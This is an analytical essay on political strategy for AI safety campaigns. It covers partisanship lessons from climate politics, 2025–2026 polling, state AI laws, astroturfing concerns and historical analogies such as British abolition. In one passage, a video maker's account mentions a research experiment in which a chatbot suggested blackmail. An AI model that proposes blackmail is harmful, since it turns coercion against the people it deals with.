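One explanation is that an issue becomes partisan because the movement behind it does. Its leaders endorse one party's candidates and take up that party's other causes, and voters on the other side conclude that the movement is not for them. If this is what usually happens, campaigners can avoid the danger by sending experts to brief officials from both parties instead of building a movement.

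The other explanation is that politicians make an issue partisan. An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other leader that shows followers which side of an issue is theirs. Few people have firm opinions about a new, technical subject, so they copy politicians they trust. They may also reject whatever a politician they dislike supports, which political scientists call out-party cue taking. On this account, one speech can make an issue partisan even if no movement exists. The worst thing campaigners could do would be to recruit a famous politician as their champion, and they would be wise to win over voters in both parties before politicians take sides. Private briefings would still be fairly safe, because a politician who says nothing in public sends no cue.

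The forum writer suggests that people outside government who make money by keeping others angry may be a third cause of partisanship. In this view, most politicians, though not Trump, want to get things done and will work with the other side. But the writer also suspects that a few enthusiasts arguing on the social network X may be enough to make politicians take sides. If so, even a campaign aimed only at experts offers limited protection against AI safety becoming partisan.

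### How environmentalists lost the Republicans

American environmentalism is a good test because pollsters have asked about it for half a century. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment, according to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. That gap closed during the 1980s, while Ronald Reagan was trying to shrink the government, and then reopened. On a similar Gallup question, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

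Some countries have not divided over the environment as the United States has. In 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed 17 rich countries and found no significant gap between left and right on the issue in seven of them, including Britain, France and South Korea. French and South Korean voters are about as divided as Americans on politics in general, so political division does not always extend to the environment.

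Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts study, therefore blames particular people's choices. His *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, also from AI Impacts, tells the story. Reagan praised the international agreement to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. In 1992 George H. W. Bush's administration supported the UN's climate convention, and the Senate approved it without a roll-call vote.

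By then environmentalists were drawing closer to the Democrats. As a student, Al Gore had learned about climate change from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study it. As a congressman in the 1980s, he led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the drought and heat of 1988, environmental groups took up global warming, partly because it united people who had campaigned separately on forests, pollution and energy. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly avoided party politics endorsed them. Heninger thinks environmentalists never seriously looked for a Republican of similar standing.

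The new administration then proposed two policies that were easy to attack. Its 1993 energy tax applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, and Congress added so many exemptions that the tax's supporters abandoned it. In the 1994 elections, the tax hurt members who had backed it, though gun control also hurt the Democrats, and Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. In 1997 the Senate declared unanimously that it would not accept a climate treaty that bound rich countries and exempted developing ones. Gore then flew to Kyoto and helped conclude such a treaty, which Clinton signed but never sent to the Senate.

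Meanwhile, fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Conservative think tanks took the industry's money and published doubts about climate science, but few had a position on climate change before 1996. Heninger thinks environmentalists could have won some of them over in the early 1990s.

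*A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* finds very little support for that claim. The reviewer also argues that Heninger shows almost nothing about the movement's choices, unless Gore and Clinton count as part of it. The reviewer's alternative explanation is that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had incompatible interests, and each had enough power to win over a party. On this account, they clashed in the 1990s because politicians first proposed policies then that would seriously cut the companies' profits.

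This explanation is plausible, but Britain also had a large oil industry, and its Conservatives kept supporting climate policy. The difference may be that American companies can spend far more on elections. AI companies can too, but Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties. Unlike the oil industry, the AI industry has not yet given either party a strong financial reason to defend it against the other.

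### What Republicans heard from Democrats

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether politicians' statements caused the split. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, with quarterly figures from 2001. They used software to count the messages about climate change from each party's politicians in the news, then checked whether the messages in one period helped predict scepticism in the next.

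A simple version of such a test is the equation S(t) = a + b·S(t−1) + c·D(t−1), where S(t) is Republican scepticism in quarter t and D(t−1) is the number of Democratic messages in the quarter before. If c is clearly above zero, past Democratic messages and past scepticism together predict current scepticism better than past scepticism alone, which statisticians call Granger causality. According to Big Think, increases in Democratic messages came before increases in Republican scepticism, while changes in scepticism did not predict changes in the messages.

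Despite its name, Granger causality doesn't prove that one thing caused the other. Suppose a climate bill is coming up for a vote. Democrats give speeches about it, and conservative radio hosts spend the next few months attacking it. Scepticism would rise after the speeches even if only the radio hosts had changed anyone's mind.

To deal with this problem, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Participants read a statement of the scientific consensus on climate change together with a cue from a Democratic or a Republican politician. Republicans who saw Democrats endorsing the science reported more sceptical views. The influence of radio hosts can't explain this result. However, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so the sample was not typical of the country, and it is unclear how long the effect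 lasted.

The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* describes what Republicans were hearing about climate change. At times more than half of news stories on the subject mentioned leading Democrats, who almost always supported action. Republican politicians appeared less and less often after 2001, and eventually in fewer than one story in ten. While George W. Bush was president, under 20% of Republican politicians' messages cast doubt on the science. Republicans who followed the news would have heard a clear message from Democrats and a confused one from their own party.

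George Marshall, who works on climate communication, replied in Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide* that the researchers had overstated the influence of politicians and the media. They reported that climate deniers appeared in no more than 25% of articles, which he thought was still a lot. He has a point, since people also hear about climate change from friends, churches and talk radio, which a count of newspaper and television stories would miss.

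*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) provides separate evidence that cues matter. Among conservatives, following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of doubt about climate change, but it had no influence on whether they rejected evolution. People had been arguing about evolution for more than a century, so a politician's remark was unlikely to change many minds. Superintelligence is much newer to most voters, and their views on it are probably as easy to change as views on climate change were in the 1990s.

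### Al Gore as a messenger

Gore featured heavily in climate news for two years after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. He appeared in 48% of Fox News stories about climate change in 2006 and 57% in 2007, according to Merkley and Stecula's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth* in The Conversation. Jim Inhofe, the Republican senator best known for denying climate change, appeared in none in 2006 and 1% in 2007. On the main networks, Gore appeared in 23% of climate stories in 2007. Gallup found that 75% of Republicans disliked him around the time of the film's release.

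Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) points out that the partisan gap on climate change widened on several measures between 2006 and 2008. But the gap had been growing since the 1990s, and a presidential election was also approaching. Merkley and Stecula claim only that Gore "likely played a role". New Scientist said it would be going too far to say he caused the split, but called him a lightning rod for it.

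The Kyoto debate provides stronger evidence, because researchers surveyed the public just before and just after it. During the debate, the Clinton administration campaigned for the treaty, and both climate scientists and sceptics got far more attention than usual. Overall support for action stayed the same, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

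Gore knew climate change well and had worked on it for decades. The harm came from who he was, the Democrat Republicans had voted against in 2000, rather than from anything he said. Checking every fact in his film and training him for every interview would not have prevented it.

Gore also helped the campaign. The reviewer of Heninger's report thinks that without him, perhaps neither party would have supported serious action. He came very close to winning the presidency in 2000, and American climate policy could have been very different if he had.

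### Movements or famous advocates?

The climate evidence is strongest against campaigning by famous politicians. Merkley and Stecula measured what Democratic politicians said and tested politicians' cues in an experiment, so their work doesn't show whether a march by people with no known party would also have put Republicans off. The evidence against campaigning by scientists who stay out of elections is also weak, and the experiment by Kotcher and his colleagues suggests that most kinds of advocacy do them little harm.

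Environmental groups helped make their issue partisan by endorsing Clinton and relying on Democratic allies. AI campaigns of any size could avoid both mistakes. A movement has one disadvantage, because it can't stop its local groups and partners from sounding aligned with one party. But it isn't clear that this matters much while few voters have heard of them.

Elmore's remedy, a broad coalition, may not prevent partisanship. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* also recommends one and cites the climate movement as a model, because its members treat floods, heat waves and failed harvests as parts of one problem. It credits decades of such work with making possible the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy. But that coalition covered a wide range of issues and a much narrower range of political views. No Republican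 voted for the act, and in 2025 Republicans ended or cut short many of its tax credits.

An AI coalition could repeat this. The partners in the October walkout were mostly progressive, so they made that coalition larger but not much harder to associate with one party. One conservative church group or veterans' organisation would probably have done more to keep it from being seen as partisan than ten more climate groups.

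AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* finds that as environmentalism became more partisan, public support stayed flat or fell, Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and presidents kept reversing each other's decisions. AI policy has already had one such reversal, when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. One party's help might still be worth having for a campaign that wants transparency rules. It would not be enough for PauseAI, which wants a treaty, because the US Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, and neither party is likely to have that many seats.

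### Where the parties stand on AI

American politicians have not divided by party on AI as they did on climate change. Bannon and Blackburn, both on the right, defended state AI laws, while Warner and Fetterman rejected a data centre bill from Sanders, a fellow member of the Senate's Democratic caucus. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Republican voters therefore hear Trump and Bannon disagree, a much less clear cue than Democrats gave on climate change.

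This is nearly the reverse of the scenario Elmore feared. Trump has rejected the slogan, so the danger is that his opponents will adopt it because he rejected it, and that Republicans will start to treat support for a pause as disloyalty.

Voters in both parties are worried about AI, but the gap between the parties depends on the question. In the spring of 2025, large majorities of both parties told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That June, Pew found almost no difference between the parties in the share of people who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reported agreement again a year later.

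A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found a larger gap between the parties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, rather than too slowly or at about the right speed, but Democrats were much more likely to say so than Republicans.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
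|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2021 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 31% | 45% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | About three-quarters | About half |

The parties agreed on more than the last row suggests. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party would handle AI better than the other.

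Republicans and Democrats differed more over what they would give up. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. A Politico poll from the same month shows how this could hurt a campaign for a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split over whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

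Republicans who fear AI but oppose slowing it down accept that the danger exists, unlike climate sceptics. Their objection resembles the one the Senate unanimously backed before the Kyoto Protocol, that America should not accept limits that its competitors did not. A national freeze would not meet that objection, but PauseAI's proposed treaty would if China joined and inspectors could check that it complied.

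The table's 9-point gap in 2025 and its gap of about 25 points in 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show that the gap grew. Gallup asked people whether to keep rules, while AP-NORC asked them to judge the current pace, and their answers to that partly reflect their opinion of the president. Someone who approves of Trump might call the pace "about right" and still want strict rules. Only Pew's comparison uses much the same question twice, and it shows a 14-point gap disappearing between 2021 and 2025, mostly because Democrats became more worried.

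So nobody can yet say that the gap has moved with either protests or politicians' statements. The change Pew found came when AI protests in America drew about a dozen people, so the protests are very unlikely to have caused it. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a more likely cause, though it doesn't explain why Democrats' views changed more. The 2026 polls fit the theory of elite cues slightly better, because the parties differ most on speed and China, the issues on which Trump has been clearest. But many Republicans already prioritized growth and competition with China before he said anything about AI.

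AP-NORC finished its survey before the October walkout and the November elections, so its September figures will provide a baseline if it asks the same question again. Pollsters could learn more by also asking whether respondents had heard of the walkout and whether they knew Trump's position, since neither could have influenced people who were unaware of it.

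## Which approach has moved governments and companies?

A campaign can keep to its message, avoid scandal and stay on good terms with both parties without changing any laws. The evidence on what does change laws is weak, because we can't observe how 2025 would have gone without the protests or without the open letters, and several kinds of pressure usually arrive together. For each decision, we can still ask who wrote the text, who argued for it in public, who organised supporters, and whether officials seemed to be responding to any of them.

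### Biden's executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. That December, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had helped draft these rules. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy.

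Prominent people helped bring about the order. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared that spring, and Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. Civil rights groups had pressed for protection against biased algorithms, which the order also addressed. PauseAI was five months old and its first protest had drawn five people, so a public movement deserves almost none of the credit.

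Trump had promised to repeal the order and did so on his first day back in office, in January 2025. No organised group of voters punished him for it. This fits Fournes's argument that restrictions without public support don't last, but presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders, including popular ones. Some of the work also survived. The new administration renamed but kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the order.

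### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 had far more support than Biden's order, but it failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 with the help of three advocacy groups, including Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe.

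Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, over 100 Hollywood figures and the actors' union. Polls commissioned by supporters found large majorities in favour, though opponents objected to the polls' wording. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with several leading investors and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi.

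Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He may have believed this, or wanted to protect an industry that is very important to California. Either way, the bill's famous supporters and favourable polls did not make a veto too risky for him. Its supporters had no large group of voters likely to remember the veto at the next election.

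### The 99–1 vote

The main victory involving public anger came in July 2025, when the Senate removed a budget bill's ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Leicht credits popular hostility, which Bannon and Blackburn voiced. This is his opinion, and he wanted to show that safety groups need not organise the public. He also leaves out some powerful organisations.

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the ban. They didn't need a movement to persuade them, because the ban would have taken away their own powers. Child safety groups and musicians also opposed it. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, had recently passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Blackburn agreed on a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's chief backer, then abandoned it within about a day as these groups and Bannon's allies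 objected.

The final count makes the opposition look more united than it was, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed and the ban was certain to fail. Amodei had argued against the ban in the New York Times, but there is little sign that fear of superintelligence decided many votes.

The musicians and governors could help stop the ban without wanting the same AI policy. The dispute continued after their win, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

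### The state laws that followed

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirement for outside audits. Encode was again a sponsor, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

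New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a repeat offence from $30 million to $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois later enacted its own law, SB 315.

These laws are the best evidence that insider advocacy works. Specialists drafted them, small policy groups promoted them, and governors signed them without any large march. The laws had to be modest to get signed, and none of them stops a company from building a more capable model.

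Movement builders could reply that SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate. Simpson and his colleagues found no such benefit from a more radical agenda, but they tested members of the public. A governor who has just angered a bill's supporters may have his own reasons to sign a milder one. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that Newsom liked the second bill better.

### The White House accord

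Prominent people had perhaps their best chance to win federal rules in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The companies themselves were among those demanding federal and international rules, according to the Guardian report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump described it as self-policing.

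The president therefore responded to alarmed executives within weeks but gave them less than they had publicly asked for. Some of them may have been content with that, since a company can call for a law it doesn't expect to pass and then sign a promise that requires little of it.

Voters do not seem to have pushed Trump to do more. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. Protest crowds were still small, and the national walkout came three weeks after the accord, so it could not have influenced the terms.

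Expert drafting contributed to Biden's order and to the state laws. Marches had little detectable effect on any of the five decisions. This is only weak evidence against a public movement, because no large movement for AI safety existed when governments made those decisions.

### What has moved companies

AI companies have sometimes yielded to their staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in February 2025. The employees had leverage that hunger strikers outside an office lack, because their skills made them hard to replace.

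In May 2025, OpenAI backed down from a plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. Former employees, law professors and Hinton had written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to stop the plan, and local charities had also campaigned against it. OpenAI said it changed the plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The letter mattered because its recipients could take the company to court.

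### Wide agreement, few votes

Polls find wide support for controlling AI, but politicians have mostly felt free to ignore it, probably because of salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Pollsters measured salience several times in the autumn of 2026, and their results appear in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), which covers a New York Times and Siena University poll, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

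| What voters or adults said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | AP-NORC, autumn | About 80% |
| AI data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | NBC exit poll, November | More than half |
| AI is very important to my vote | Pew, October | 44% |
| AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% |
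| AI or data centres will be the most important issue in my vote | New York Times/Siena, September | Under 1% |

These figures are compatible because someone can call ten issues very important but name only one as the most important. In Pew's survey, AI came eleventh of sixteen issues, just above the environment and climate policy and far below the economy, which 84% called very important. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten midterm voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

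In a House race with 300,000 voters, 1% is 3,000 people. Few races are decided by so few votes, and some of those people would have voted for the same candidate anyway. A representative therefore takes a small risk by ignoring them, but may face a well-funded opponent after offending the industry.

Data centres have become a stronger issue than AI itself. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, while 8% liked such leaders. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of those who voted opposed data centres in their own community. In November, 41 local ballot measures addressed data centres, most proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Opponents of data centres won all but two.

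This is clear evidence that public opinion can change policy when people vote on it directly. Fournes calls a data centre a "very physical, concrete object of protest", and a town can refuse one. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old conservation charity, grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland.

The issue was less useful to candidates. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, suggests that candidates on all sides had turned against them, so doing so gave nobody an advantage. It also notes that voters' main concern was the price of electricity.

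That concern does little to help safety advocates. In the poll that Infobae covered, most opponents of data centres preferred limits on building to a complete ban. Their most common reason was climate change, while 18% mentioned a general distrust of AI. The poll was taken during the week of Coxon's warning, but the pollsters did not ask about AI safety, so it couldn't show how many votes that issue might change.

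### Does outside money discredit a movement?

A campaign could try to raise salience by spending money, but Leicht's warning about astroturfing applies here, and some of what he feared has since happened.

Pull the Plug describes itself as a grassroots movement started by "a small group of ordinary people". One of the founders, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer. The organisers told the Guardian that the group has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Its fundraiser says she also seeks money from members and foundations. The story spread even though the backer was not named, and srednja.hr reported it to Croatian readers.

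If this is astroturfing, it is an unusual kind. The backer is paying people to obstruct the backer's own industry, and the members who were thrown out of a London hotel appear to have meant what they shouted. But as long as the backer stays anonymous, outsiders can't rule out that a rival company benefits.

Safety groups have also paid people who make online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for video makers, required them to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society.

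Paying for a video is ordinary advertising if the audience knows who paid. Paid creators don't always agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made a paid video with ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The pressure to attract viewers may do more harm than the payments. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail, and it flopped. After he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the research paper, the video reached 10 million views.

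Opponents have noticed the funding. David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After the San Francisco march in September, the conservative site Legal Insurrection ran *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), with the word "protests" in quotation marks beneath the headline. A hostile site might have described any march this way, so the article doesn't show that the funding changed anyone's mind.

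Research on other issues supports part of Leicht's argument, because it shows that congressional staff discount messages that look mass-produced. In a 2011 report by the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, almost all the staff surveyed said a visit from a constituent could influence an undecided member. Nearly nine in ten said the same of an individual email, but only about half said so of identical emails from an organised campaign.

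Legislators don't discount organised callers completely. In an experiment for *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole recruited constituents by phone to call Michigan legislators about a pending bill against bullying in schools, and randomly chose which legislators they would call. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. On Leicht's account, these callers should have been much less persuasive because they were organised. But the legislators may not have known the calls were organised, and no industry had an interest in exposing the campaign.

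Leicht also claimed that exposure would hurt even people who had nothing to do with the money. *Poisoning the Well* (2023), by Edward Walker and Andrew Le, tested a similar idea in a survey experiment with members of the public. People who learned that an advocacy group was a front for hidden sponsors trusted advocacy groups in general less. Senators may react differently, but the result suggests that secrecy is the most dangerous part of such funding, and a movement can remove it by naming its donors before a reporter does.

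### The climate bill that insiders negotiated

The American climate bill of 2009 is a warning against relying on experts and executives. In 2007 several large environmental groups and companies, including General Electric and DuPont, formed the US Climate Action Partnership. They agreed on cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House passed a bill along these lines in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate gave up on it the next year without a vote.

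In her 2013 study of the failure, *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the partnership had bargained well with companies but built nothing in the districts of undecided members. It treated the public as an audience for advertisements and pointed to favourable polls. Meanwhile the conservative Tea Party movement was organising, and Republicans who had supported cap and trade began to fear their primary voters. John McCain, who had sponsored such bills, backed away while facing a challenger from the right.

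Skocpol compared this with Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. Its backers had struck deals with insurers and drug companies too, but they also had Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups with organisers in most states. She advised climate campaigners to build a similar network and to offer voters a visible benefit, such as a regular payment from the sale of permits.

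Her comparison covers only two bills, and they differed in ways unrelated to organising. Health reform offered many people insurance, while cap and trade risked raising energy costs during a recession. Critics such as the climate writer Joseph Romm blamed Obama for putting health first and doing too little for the climate bill. Several Democrats from coal states opposed the climate bill, and a larger movement might not have changed their minds.

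AI safety had some of the same features in 2026, including favourable polls, executives who favoured some rules and very few voters who put the issue first. The executives' support is also less certain than it looks, because a safety coalition with no supporters of its own would have little leverage to keep that support if a law began to threaten their companies' position.

### How Britain abolished the slave trade

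Miller, of PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the campaign against the slave trade should give AI protesters hope. That campaign combined the two approaches. Twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787. Thomas Clarkson travelled the country collecting evidence from sailors and ports, Olaudah Equiano published an account of his enslavement, and William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament.

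Public support grew quickly. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with around 390,000 signatures, and hundreds of thousands of people stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. The House of Commons voted 230 to 85 for gradual abolition that year, but the House of Lords delayed the matter. In 1793 Britain went to war with revolutionary France. Popular campaigns began to look like sedition, and the movement almost disappeared for a decade.

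A technical measure revived the abolitionist cause. In 1806 James Stephen, a lawyer who knew shipping well, helped draft a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies. Its supporters presented it as a way to weaken the enemy and made little use of humanitarian arguments. It passed with little opposition and ended a large part of the trade. Parliament abolished the rest the following year, with the Commons voting 283 to 16 in favour.

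Petitions had made many members of Parliament abolitionists but had not been enough to pass the law. Stephen's manoeuvre would have been pointless without those members. Historians still argue about how to divide the credit and how much the revolution in Haiti and the economics of sugar contributed.

Parliament did not abolish slavery itself until 1833. It received more than 5,000 petitions that year, but Britain had also just widened the vote, and a large revolt in Jamaica had shown that keeping slavery would be costly. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. The campaign took 46 years from the first committee to the second law, far longer than many AI campaigners think they have.

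### Harrison's estimates

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked at six kinds of technology that governments or universities had restrained. For each decision, he estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to the chance of it happening. For example, if Europe had a 40% chance of stopping approvals of GM crops without protests, his estimate would raise that to between 70% and 90%.

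| Decision | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's specific emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard's cancellation of an outdoor test for cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British cooling experiment | 10–30 |
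| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Sweden dropping its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

The numbers are judgements, and he spent only a few hours on each case. He also discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. A more serious problem is that he looked for technologies that somebody had restrained and where protest might have helped. His list therefore leaves out movements that achieved nothing, so it can't be used to estimate how often protest works.

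If the estimates are roughly right, protest did most when it had a single target that could concede, such as a university or a national government. It did much less for international agreements, such as the one PauseAI wants. Raising the chance of a treaty by even a few percentage points would matter a great deal to someone who thinks the alternative is extinction, as long as protest does not make a treaty less likely in some other way.

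He thinks protesters helped experts in two cases. One involved CFCs, chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. Scientists advising American officials pressed for a strong treaty while Friends of the Earth organised a boycott, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition. But DuPont, a leading producer, had substitutes to sell by then. The United States also expected about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. It would have gained by acting alone, and few governments now believe they would gain by slowing AI alone.

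In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the test site closed two years later. American experts then designed a programme that paid for removing the weapons and provided technical help. The protests and the programme both seem to have mattered, though giving up an inherited arsenal is a different decision from stopping a technology that a country's own companies are racing to build.

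### Risks that officials handled with little public pressure

Harrison's list has no cases in which officials acted before anyone marched. The usual example of such a case is asteroid defence. After a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, Congress asked NASA to look for large objects that might hit Earth, and in 1998 the agency set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. It reached that goal about three years late. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, in a mission that cost a little over $300 million.

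The public supported watching for dangerous asteroids without having to campaign for it. In a 2018 Pew survey, 62% of Americans said it should be a top priority for NASA. The work was cheap by the standards of space exploration, no industry lost money from it, and astronomers could count the asteroids they found.

Even so, NASA missed the harder target. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but did not provide enough money. By the deadline astronomers had found well under half.

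Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because states had an interest in keeping them. President Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969, after the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists argued inside the government that the weapons had little military use. Some members of the public were also protesting against chemical weapons in Vietnam, and a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968.

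More than a hundred countries later joined a treaty banning biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972. The treaty had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Experts had persuaded one government to give up weapons it did not much want, but neither they nor any public movement had comparable influence over the Soviet government.
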